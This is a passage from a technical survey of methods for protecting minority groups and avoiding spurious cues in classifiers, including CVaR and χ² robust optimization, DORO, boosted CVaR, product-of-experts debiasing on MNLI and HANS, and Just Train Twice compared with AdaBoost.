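*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applied objectives of this kind to fairness when group membership is not recorded. In speech recognition, for example, a company may not know its users' accents, and poor service drives people away. Users who leave stop supplying data, so the next model may serve their group even worse. In a simulation, two groups started out equal in size and accuracy. After about 300 rounds of retraining, standard training usually let one group's accuracy collapse, because small chance differences in group size kept growing. With the robust objective, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

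Their objective is closely related to CVaR. It limits how far the weights as a whole can move from uniform, measured by the χ² divergence, instead of capping each weight. Examples with losses below a threshold get no weight, as in CVaR, but above the threshold the weight grows in proportion to the excess. Suppose nine tenths of users want a setting of −1, one tenth want +1, and each user's loss is the distance from the setting they want. The average loss is lowest at −1, where the minority has a loss of 2, whereas the robust objective is lowest close to 0.

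Hashimoto and colleagues also trained text-completion systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 people to copy out ten tweets each in one dialect and then rate the system. When they used the ratings to simulate users staying and leaving, the robust objective raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other dialect. The researchers assigned each person a dialect, so people who actually speak it might give different ratings.

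The bound on a group's loss is tight when its members have similar losses and loose when a few members have very high losses in a group that does well on average. In the second case, training focuses on those few members and improves a group that was already doing well. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore warn that the minorities their method protects may differ from groups known to suffer discrimination, and they consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

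### Why standard training is already optimal

In classification there is a more basic problem. What matters in the end is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction $e$ of the examples wrong. If $e$ is at most $\alpha$, the adversary can give all $en$ errors the full cap, for a weighted loss of $en/(\alpha n)=e/\alpha$. If $e$ is larger, errors can absorb the entire weight and the loss is 1. So

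$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{1,\;e/\alpha\}.$$

CVaR never falls as the error rate $e$ rises. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) therefore concludes that the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest possible CVaR, and standard training is already meant to find that classifier.

On Waterbirds, this CVaR can be the same for classifiers with very different worst-group accuracies. A classifier that uses only the background and one that misclassifies 5% of every group both have an error of 5%, so at $\alpha=0.1$ both have a CVaR of 0.5. But the first gets every minority-group picture wrong, while the second has a worst-group accuracy of 95%. The cap applies to individual pictures, and the pictures with the most weight don't need to have anything in common.

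In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had already proved a similar result for a family of objectives that includes the χ² version. They also showed that, with two labels and the smooth losses used to train networks, such as the logistic loss, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of standard training with a steeper loss. AdaBoost's exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss in this sense, so robust training moves the loss toward AdaBoost's and makes it more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues judge that this does more harm than good in classification, partly because the adversary can reweight the data in too many ways.

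In practice, a network trained to minimize the CVaR of a smooth loss may still make fewer errors in a small group, even if it makes more errors overall. The 0/1 version of the objective can't explain this improvement, because a classifier with more overall errors is worse under that objective.

### Drawing a model at random

Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by training several models and picking one at random for each prediction. An example's loss is then the probability that it is misclassified, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

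Suppose there are five models, each 90% accurate, and every example is classified correctly by at least four of them. Each model alone has a 10% CVaR of 1, because its worst tenth consists entirely of errors. If a model is instead picked uniformly at random for each prediction, no example has an error probability above one fifth, so the 10% CVaR falls to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%. More generally, a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error $e$, because the cap on example weights limits CVaR to $e/\alpha$, and a deterministic classifier either reaches that limit or has a CVaR of 1, the maximum.

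A majority vote would always be right here, because at most one of the five models is wrong about any example. Drawing a model at random only spreads the errors more evenly. It also gives people an incentive to try again, and Zhai and colleagues mention applicants who resubmit a credit card application until a randomized model approves it.

### LPBoost and the unfair learner

Someone who has trained several models still has to decide how often to use each one. Let $q_s$ be the probability of drawing model $s$, and let $e_{is}$ be 1 if that model misclassifies example $i$ and 0 otherwise. With the same cap on the weights as before,

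$$\min_{q}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\sum_s q_s\,e_{is}\;=\;\max_{w}\;\min_{s}\;\sum_i w_i\,e_{is}.$$

The left side is the lowest CVaR that any mix of the models can reach. On the right, the adversary first chooses weights to make even the best single model do badly. Each side is a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints, and the two values are equal by linear programming duality.

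In the ten-example case from AdaBoost, the adversary's best weights gave every learner an error of 1/3. Those weights were all at most 1/9, below the cap of 0.2 that applies at $\alpha=0.5$, so no mix of the learners can have a CVaR below 1/3. Drawing the three learners equally often gives a CVaR of exactly 1/3, while a single learner has a CVaR of 0.6.

LPBoost, a boosting algorithm from 2002, solves this program. It already had a constant cap on each example's weight, and Zhai and colleagues show that setting this cap to $1/(\alpha n)$ and recording each model's correct predictions turns the original program into theirs. They cite LPBoost as their starting point, so here the shared mathematics comes with documented influence. Their version works as follows:

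1. Train a model on the weighted examples and record which ones it misclassifies.
2. Find the capped weights under which even the best model so far has the highest possible error.
3. Return to step 1 with the new weights.
4. After the last round, find the mix of models with the lowest CVaR on validation data.

Classical boosting starts with a weak learner and aims for high average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues instead assume an "unfair learner", which for any weights on the training examples returns a model with a weighted error of at most some number $g$, but may distribute the errors unevenly. This is a more natural description of a neural network. Boosting makes up for the unfairness by combining models. With enough of them, and a small addition to the algorithm that keeps the weights spread out, the ensemble's CVaR on the training data comes as close to $g$ as desired.

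The learner has to be strong from the start, because predicting with one randomly drawn model can't cancel errors the way a vote does. If every model has a weighted error of 0.3, AdaBoost's vote can eventually classify the whole training set correctly, but a randomly drawn model may still be wrong about a hard example 30% of the time.

Changing $\alpha$ in this algorithm requires retraining all the models. AdaLPBoost, a version that takes less compute, trains a single set of models and then computes a separate mix of them for each $\alpha$. During training, it multiplies an example's weight by about 2.7 whenever a model misclassifies that example. This is AdaBoost's update with a fixed factor and no cap on the weights. If whole groups replace the individual examples and all the models get equal probability, the method becomes group DRO.

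Zhai and colleagues tested AdaLPBoost on COMPAS, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50 or 100 networks per ensemble. For small $\alpha$, the ensemble's CVaR on test data was much lower than that of a single network trained the standard way. For large $\alpha$ the two were almost equal, because the linear program gave nearly all the probability to the first network, which was also trained the standard way. On the two CIFAR datasets, performance improved little after 30 networks, and training that many took three to six times as long as standard training.

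The improvement came with worse performance on examples in the majority. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reweighting, because the experiments did not include a comparison with a random draw among several ordinarily trained networks, which would also spread the errors. The experiments did not measure worst-group accuracy either, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the model with the lowest CVaR does not necessarily have the lowest worst-group loss.

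### Outliers

Four of the same researchers had already found that this kind of training works poorly on real data. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on COMPAS with the CVaR and χ² objectives. Both gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than standard training, and accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass through the data to the next. The training loss still fell steadily, so the optimization was working.

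To test their suspicion that outliers were causing the instability, the researchers trained a network in the standard way, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both robust objectives were stable and beat standard training. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the labels, standard training got only slightly worse, while the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

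The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, because removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss may also remove people from a group the model serves badly. Roh and colleagues found that the smallest group in COMPAS had the highest loss throughout training.

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization, discards a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the highest losses before it applies the robust objective. On CelebA, with batches of 400 photographs, $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the CVaR version drops the two photographs with the highest loss in each batch and trains on roughly the next 80. An example's weight is zero when its loss is low, positive when its loss is high, and zero again when its loss is extreme, much as in RobustBoost. More recently, *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) also adds a filter for poorly fitting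 observations to a robust objective.

The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.3% / 68.8% | 95.0% / 53.9% | 92.0% / 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.5% / 68.2% | 82.8% / 66.4% | 89.1% / 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4% / 69.1% | 92.9% / 72.2% | 90.5% / 68.0% |
| χ² | 67.9% / 67.3% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 90.1% / 65.6% |
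| χ² with DORO | 69.6% / 69.2% | 82.2% / 68.3% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in every case, although the gain for χ² on CelebA is well within the margin of error. The clearest improvement is for CVaR on CelebA, where DORO also recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost. It also made training steadier, reducing the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through CelebA from 11.5 points with CVaR to 4.0. Worst-group accuracy still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points, compared with 21.5 for CVaR and 8.6 for standard training.

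The settings that worked best are hard to reconcile with the theory. The bound covers CelebA's blond men only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.0085, their share of the training set, but the best $\alpha$ for CVaR with DORO was 0.2, more than twenty times as large. DORO can help only if outliers have higher losses than the group it is supposed to protect. An $\epsilon$ of 0.005 corresponds to about 814 photographs in CelebA, which has 1,387 of blond men, so an $\epsilon$ not much larger would discard most of the blond men if they had the highest losses.

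### Doubts about reweighting

Zhai, who was first author on both papers, has since become more skeptical. *Contextures*, Zhai's doctoral thesis (2025), calls reweighting and robust optimization "quite heuristic" and describes their results as mixed. It cites a large comparison in which such methods did no better than well-tuned standard training on most real datasets, and warns researchers to "be very cautious of our heuristics".

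Part of the reason is that a large network can fit all of its training data however the examples are weighted. Zhai proves that, for very wide networks trained with a squared loss, reweighted and standard training lead to almost the same predictions, provided that the example weights converge to positive values. In a small demonstration with a linear model and six images of digits (five zeros and a one), standard training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters unless a penalty on large parameters was strong enough to keep the training loss above zero. The theorem covers any fixed upweight factor, but not CVaR training, which gives most examples no weight.

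### Choosing a model without group labels

All the accuracies in the DORO table depend on group labels in the validation set, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose settings and to decide which version of each network to keep. They also tried choosing the version without group labels on CelebA:

| Version chosen by | Standard training, worst group | CVaR with DORO, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-group accuracy | 53.9% | 72.2% |
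| Highest average accuracy | 45.8% | 45.4% |
| Lowest CVaR | 44.8% | 39.8% |
| Lowest DORO loss | 44.5% | 41.3% |

Without group labels, the advantage over standard training disappeared. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy on the worst fraction of the validation data wouldn't help either, because by the formula $\min\{1,e/\alpha\}$, that is almost the same as choosing by average accuracy.

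The difficulty arises because CVaR assumes nothing about the groups, so the worst tenth of the data need not be a group that anyone cares about. Zhai and colleagues infer from the theorem of Hu and colleagues that no selection rule can be guaranteed to beat average accuracy for every possible set of groups. A better rule has to assume something about the groups, such as SiH's assumption that the misleading cue is easier to learn than the real task.

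## Learning what a biased language model gets wrong

CVaR training makes no assumptions about the groups it is supposed to protect. By 2019, however, researchers in language processing knew several of the misleading cues their models relied on, so they trained one model that could use only those cues, then trained a second model on what the first left unexplained.

### Shortcuts in natural language inference

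Their main test case was natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI (MNLI). Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the second sentence follows from the first. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label (entailment, contradiction or neither). They often saved time by negating the premise to get a contradiction, so negations predict that label. A hypothesis that repeats many of the premise's words usually follows from the premise.

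*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) measures how well such cues predict the label when the premise is hidden. A classifier that read only the hypotheses got 52.5% of MNLI right, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, the figures were 61.8% and 34.2%.

The HANS test set exposes the overlap shortcut. In each of its 30,000 pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". BERT, the 2018 language model used in most of these experiments, gets about 84% on MNLI but only 62% or 63% on HANS, because it usually answers "entailment". Pairs with high overlap but no entailment are in effect a minority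 group in MNLI.

### Fitting the residual

He and colleagues call their method DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". It has three steps:

1. Train a biased model $f_s$ on deliberately insufficient input $I(x)$, such as the hypothesis alone.
2. Freeze it, and train a main model $f_d$ on the full input so that the sum of the two models' scores fits the labels:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{i}\ell\big(f_s(I(x_i))+f_d(x_i;\phi),\;y_i\big)$$

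3. Discard $f_s$ and use only $f_d$ on new data.

Each model gives every label a score. Adding the models' scores is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to 1, so researchers also call this method a product of experts.

Let $p_a$ be the combined probability of the correct label. Under the usual loss, $-\log p_a$, a training step pushes the main model's score for that label up in proportion to $1-p_a$. If the biased model is certain of the correct label, $p_a$ is already 1 and the example contributes nothing. If the biased model gives all labels equal probability, training is the same as usual. The table shows the push in between, with three labels and the remaining probability split evenly:

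| Biased model | Push when the main model gives the correct label 33% | Push when it gives 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 90% on the correct label | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 90% on a wrong label | 0.95 | 0.51 |

When the biased model is wrong, the push on the main model starts at 1.4 times what it would be in standard training and grows to five times, because the main model has to outweigh the biased one. A fixed upweight factor would multiply the push by the same amount throughout training.

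He and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with three biased models. One read only the hypothesis, one saw both sentences as unordered words, and one used hand-built features such as word overlap and negation. They also tried simply dropping every example that the biased model got right. HANS has three kinds of misleading pair: rearranged words, a misleading fragment ("The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced"), and a clause that need not be true ("The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail "The artist slept"). The HANS columns give F1 scores for recognizing non-entailment, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

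| Training | MNLI accuracy | Rearranged | Fragment | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| DRiFt, unordered words | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| DRiFt, hand-built features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Dropping, hand-built features | 51.7% | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

The model in the last row had an F1 of at most 10 on the entailed pairs, even though its HANS result looks good. Dropping the easy examples leaves mostly those on which the shortcut fails, so the model probably learned to predict the opposite of the shortcut. DRiFt reduces the influence of easy examples without removing them all, and its F1 on entailed pairs also rose by 2 to 18 points.

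Oddly, the hypothesis-only model helped most with rearranged words, even though it never sees the premise and so cannot measure overlap. DRiFt also trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four, which may account for some of the gain.

How much performance drops on ordinary data depends on both models. With the hand-built features, a simpler network that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MNLI, because the biased model had already learned much of what such a network could learn. A narrower biased model reduces performance less. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), performance on SNLI fell by only 0.2 points, though the resulting model still handled negation poorly. BERT trained with DRiFt also handled negation poorly. On a test that appends "false is not true" to sentences, its F1 for entailment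 was at best 17.9, compared with 2.4 under standard training.

### Why the first learner is discarded

DRiFt's second step has the same form as a round of gradient boosting, which extends AdaBoost's procedure to other losses. Gradient boosting also holds the earlier learners fixed and trains a new one to reduce the loss of their summed output. But after training, DRiFt predicts with $f_d$ alone, whereas boosting would predict with $f_s+f_d$.

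Suppose there are only two labels, equally common, and 80% of the training pairs with a negation are contradictions. The biased model then gives odds of 4 to 1 for contradiction whenever a pair contains a negation. If the main model, using the rest of the pair, favors entailment by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 3 for contradiction. The combined prediction is better as long as new data come from the same crowd workers. If negation no longer predicts the label, the main model's own prediction, a 75% chance of entailment, is better. Boosting keeps its first learner because it improves average accuracy, while DRiFt trains its first model to learn the shortcut and then discards that model.

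Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, developed the same method at the same time and give a justification. Let $x^b$ be the misleading cue and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the input. If the two are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(y\mid x^{b})}{p(y)}.$$

When the labels are equally common, training the product to match the left side encourages the main model to learn $p(y\mid x^{-b})$, the prediction without the cue.

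The independence assumption can fail. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI hypotheses that usually matched the label, and a second token that showed when the first was random. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model in the random cases, giving the label indicated by the first token a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it 33%. Letting the main model scale the biased model's scores for each example fixed this and raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%.

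### Weights instead of sums

Clark and colleagues also tested plain upweighting. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of $p_b$, the example gets a weight of $1-p_b$. For BERT this worked at least as well as adding scores:

| Training | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Weight $1-p_b$ | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |

They warn that HANS scores varied a lot between runs, so the gap between the last two rows may mean little.

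Upweighting helps little when a cue rules out a label without identifying the right one. In another experiment, the added token almost always named a wrong label. The biased model could only split its probability between the other two, so nearly every example had a $p_b$ of about 50% and nearly the same weight. With the tokens randomized, upweighting reached 70.4%, against 68.1% for standard training and 77.3% for the product. The product helps more because it uses the biased model's probabilities for all the labels, including the one that model has ruled out.

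*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) raises the weight to a power, $(1-p_b)^{\gamma}$, and calls the result debiased focal loss. The paper reports gains of up to 7.4 points on HANS and 9.8 points on a fact-checking test with this loss and a product of experts. SiH later used the same weighting formula with $\gamma=0.7$.

Discarding the biased model does not remove the cue from the main model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that debiasing can make the cue easier to extract from a model's internal representations. The main model may learn to detect the cue to avoid relying on it.

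### A weak learner finds the shortcut

All of these methods need someone to identify the shortcut first. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. Their biased model is TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and trains on the full input in the standard way. They call it a "weak learner" because it has little capacity, which they expected to make it rely on surface cues. In boosting, a weak learner is one that need only do slightly better than guessing, whereas TinyBERT gets 67% on MNLI, about twice the accuracy of guessing.

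To check this, they categorized 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43%, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation. For example, it judged that "Jon didn't say anything" contradicted a premise describing a man standing in silence. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment for two sentences that shared at least five words. The breakdown does not show how many of the 1,000 labels were wrong, and a product of experts would give those examples the most weight too.

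Sanh and colleagues then trained BERT in a product with the frozen TinyBERT, and also with a mixture of that loss and the standard one. The results are averages over six runs:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, standard training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, mixed loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

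Overall accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, about what Clark and colleagues got with a biased model built for the purpose. Accuracy rose 30 points on non-entailed pairs but fell 17 points on entailed ones.

The method works poorly if the weak learner is too strong. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones. It got 28% of MNLI right, which is worse than guessing. A stronger weak learner predicts more examples correctly and with high confidence, so the main model learns mainly from the few that contradict the shortcut and ends up reversing the shortcut, as in the experiment that dropped easy examples.

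Another way to weaken the first model is to give it less data. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses a copy of the main model trained on only a few thousand examples, on the grounds that a model's rapid early progress comes mostly from surface patterns. Training the main model in a product of experts with this copy gave 70.7% accuracy on HANS and 80.7% on MNLI.

### Forgettable examples

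In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) select examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. In five passes through MNLI with a simple network that ignores word order, they found 63,390 forgettable examples among 392,703.

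The known shortcuts tend to fail on these examples. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negation or a similar word, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so these words no longer indicate contradiction. The two sentences in an entailed pair normally share more words than those in other pairs, but among the forgettable examples they share fewer.

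Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT on all of MNLI, then trained it further on only the forgettable examples, at a lower learning rate. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Further training on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%. On PAWS, a test of whether two questions with similar words mean the same thing, the method raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%.

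The first round of training is essential. BERT trained only on the forgettable examples scored 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% when trained on the same number of random examples. The simple network's forgettable examples worked better than BERT's own, which gave 68.9% on HANS, and better than the examples with the highest final loss.

Some of the improvement comes from a change in the threshold for answering "entailment". Before the second round, BERT could already tell many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones, but only if it required a very high probability before answering "entailment". After the second round, the best threshold was 50%. The method did not help on several other tests, including one that rules out hypothesis-only shortcuts, though the score on that test rose from 76.5% to 78.0% when the forgettable examples came from a network that read only the hypothesis.

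Knowing the shortcut still seems to help. On HANS, Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports 69.8% for a product of experts with a known bias, 59.8% when the biased model had to find the bias, and 58.3% for *Just Train Twice*. Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% for standard training, 63.8% for a product of experts and 58.2% for *Just Train Twice*. Ravuru and Srivastava also edited surface patterns out of sentences and found that nine of the ten patterns they tested affected BERT's predictions.

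### Gradient descent in function space

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, make the connection to boosting explicit. Their method, GGD, treats the combined scores of all the models as a point that moves downhill on the loss, with each new model supplying a step. If the biased models together give label $j$ a probability of $\sigma_j$, the direction of steepest descent for that label's score is

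$$y_j-\sigma_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Gradient boosting would fit the next learner to these numbers. Han and colleagues first replace the negative ones with zero, which leaves only $1-\sigma_y$ for the correct label $y$. If the main model gives that label a probability of $p_y$, its loss is

$$-(1-\sigma_y)\log p_y.$$

Clark and colleagues used this same weight. With two labels, boosting with the logistic loss also gives an example this weight before rescaling. The mathematics is therefore close to that of boosting, and here the influence is documented too, since Han and colleagues cite boosting and describe their strategy as similar. They explain that boosting needs weak learners because a strong one would overfit the training data at once, whereas GGD deliberately lets its biased models overfit the shortcut and then discards them.

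On Waterbirds, these weights would balance the labels within each background. A model that sees only the background and gives accurate probabilities would assign "landbird" a probability of 98.4% on land. The 3,498 landbirds there would get a weight of 0.016 each and the 56 waterbirds 0.984 each, so both kinds would have a total weight of about 55. On water, both totals would be about 157. But the weights of all 4,795 pictures would add up to only 424, or 9% of their original total.

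Han and colleagues found that this loss of data can hurt the main model, a problem they call bias over-estimation. The biased models predict so many examples confidently that the main model has too few left to learn from. To fix this, they change the weight to $1-\lambda_t\sigma_y$ and raise $\lambda_t$ from 0 to 1 during training. Every example starts with full weight, and the easy ones gradually lose most of theirs. They take this idea from curriculum learning.

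They tested this on handwritten digits with colored backgrounds, where 99.9% of the training images had the color assigned to their digit. The biased model looked at one pixel at a time, so it could see color but not shape:

| $\lambda_t$ | Accuracy with random colors | Accuracy with the training colors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 71.3% | 91.4% |
| 0.95 | 63.4% | 100.0% |
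| Rising from 0 to 1 | 70.2% | 99.6% |

At $\lambda_t=0.95$, even an example that the biased model predicts with certainty keeps 5% of its weight, which was enough to restore accuracy on the training colors.

Over-estimation also occurred in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures but can often guess the answer from the question alone. With $\lambda_t=1$, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 57.0% on a test whose usual answers differ from those in training, but fell from 63.6% to 59.5% on ordinary data. For questions beginning "is this", the weights had reversed the usual balance of answers. Gradually raising $\lambda_t$ instead improved both scores, to 59.4% and 62.2%.

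If nobody knows the shortcut, GGD can use a second copy of the main network as its biased model. On the colored digits, with $\lambda_t$ rising, this version reached 48.9% accuracy with random colors, compared with 70.7% for the version with the pixel-based model in the same set of experiments. A full-sized copy can learn the digits' shapes as well as their colors, and whatever it learns about shape reduces the weight of examples the main model needs. If every training image had the matching color, the biased model in either version would eventually be right about all of them, and the main model would have nothing left to learn from.

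## Just Train Twice

Researchers in language processing kept their first model biased by restricting its input, its capacity or its training data. *Just Train Twice*, which Liu and colleagues introduced for both images and text, instead trains an ordinary network on all the data in the standard way but stops early. The training examples that this network misclassifies then count more when a second network of the same kind is trained from scratch.

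### The algorithm

The method needs a training set without group labels and two numbers, $T$ and $\lambda$:

1. Train the identification model on the whole training set with standard training, and stop after $T$ passes.
2. Collect every training example that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
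4. Train the final model on the new set with standard training, and use it alone for predictions.

With $\lambda=1$, the final model comes from standard training. Liu and colleagues repeat the procedure with several values of $T$, $\lambda$ and ordinary settings such as the learning rate. They keep the final model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The method uses group labels only to make this choice.

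The identification model has to stop before it fits all the training data, because the error set would then be empty. If it stops too early, it makes mistakes on examples of every kind. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of passes $T$ from 20 to 100 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and dropped on either side. They chose 60 passes for Waterbirds, two each for MultiNLI and CivilComments, and one for CelebA, which has 34 times as many training pictures as Waterbirds.

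Other settings also limit how closely the network fits the training data. On Waterbirds, the learning rate was a hundredth of the one that worked best for standard training, and the penalty on large parameters was 10,000 times as strong. The final model used the same settings, and it also benefited from the strong penalty, as group DRO does.

### Results

Liu and colleagues compared their method with standard training, CVaR training, group DRO and *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). *Learning from Failure* trains two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss that gives more weight to examples it already gets right, which keeps it biased. Training for the second weights each example by the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses on that example.

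The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Only group DRO used group labels for the training data, but all five methods used them on the validation set:

| Dataset | Standard training | CVaR | Learning from Failure | *Just Train Twice* | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
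| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

*Just Train Twice* closed an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so the 95% is less impressive than it looks.

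Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points across the four datasets. The largest drop was 7.6 points on CelebA, where group DRO lost only 2.7 points and still did better on the worst group, blond men. Most of the drop on CelebA therefore comes from this method and isn't necessary for improving accuracy on that group.

The improvement on images has replicated better than the one on MultiNLI. Li and colleagues reran the published code with three random seeds and got worst-group accuracies of 86.8% on Waterbirds, 78.7% on CelebA, and 68.1% on MultiNLI, the last almost the same as with standard training. On CivilComments they got 77.7%, far higher than the original paper reported, and they do not explain the difference.

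### Compared with AdaBoost

AdaBoost trains many models and reweights the data after each one. *Just Train Twice* reweights the data only once, so each example has a weight of either 1 or $\lambda$, and the weights can't compound. Updating the error set frequently during the second training run made the results worse.

AdaBoost usually works with learners that are too simple to fit the data, whereas *Just Train Twice* limits the training of an identification model that could fit it. The final model has to be strong because it makes every prediction alone. AdaBoost would also give the identification model a vote, but discarding it makes sense because, as in DRiFt, a model that relies on the background is useful only while the background predicts the label.

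*Just Train Twice* also differs from AdaBoost in aiming for worst-group rather than average accuracy. But its loss has no group term, so this goal affects the result only through the choice of $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings. The chosen $\lambda$ therefore indicates how much extra weight the worst group needed.

### How large the upweight factor is

AdaBoost would multiply the weight of each mistake, relative to the other examples, by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the identification model's error rate. Liu and colleagues do not report $\varepsilon$, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The Waterbirds error set contains 49 of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land (87.5%), and these make up 19.1% of the set. The whole set therefore contains about 257 pictures, or 5.4% of the training data, which is $\varepsilon$. AdaBoost's factor would be about 18,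 whereas Liu and colleagues chose 100 by tuning.

The same calculation gives approximate figures for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples in the error set | AdaBoost's factor | Chosen $\lambda$ | Share of total weight on the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.4% | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| CelebA | 8.6% | 11 | 50 | 82% |
| MultiNLI | 29% | 2.4 | 6 | 71% |
| CivilComments | 11% | 8 | 6 | 43% |

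AdaBoost's factor always puts half of the total weight on the mistakes, but on Waterbirds a $\lambda$ of 100 puts 85% there. The identification model would have a weighted error of 85% on the new training set, and a model that reversed all its predictions would have an error of 15%. Training therefore pushes the final model toward the opposite predictions. The final model's average accuracy was 93.3%, so it did not simply reverse them. A network that recognizes the birds can classify both the upweighted examples and the others correctly.

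AdaBoost's factor would balance the backgrounds in Waterbirds if the identification model misclassified exactly the minority groups, but it does not. Based on the group shares that Liu and colleagues report for the error set, a factor of 18 would give waterbirds about 20% of the weight among pictures with land backgrounds and 71% among those with water backgrounds, so the background would still be a useful cue. With a factor of 100, the shares would be 56% and 67%, and the background would do little to predict the label. The two shares would be equal only at a factor of around 170, so even 100 does not reverse the cue.

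Li and colleagues also found that large factors work better on Waterbirds. In their own method, a factor of 20 gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.1%, and 50 gave 85.6%. Every factor they tried from 70 to 180 gave between 88.4% and 90.1%. Their error set comes from a more strongly biased model, so AdaBoost's factor for that set may not be 18.

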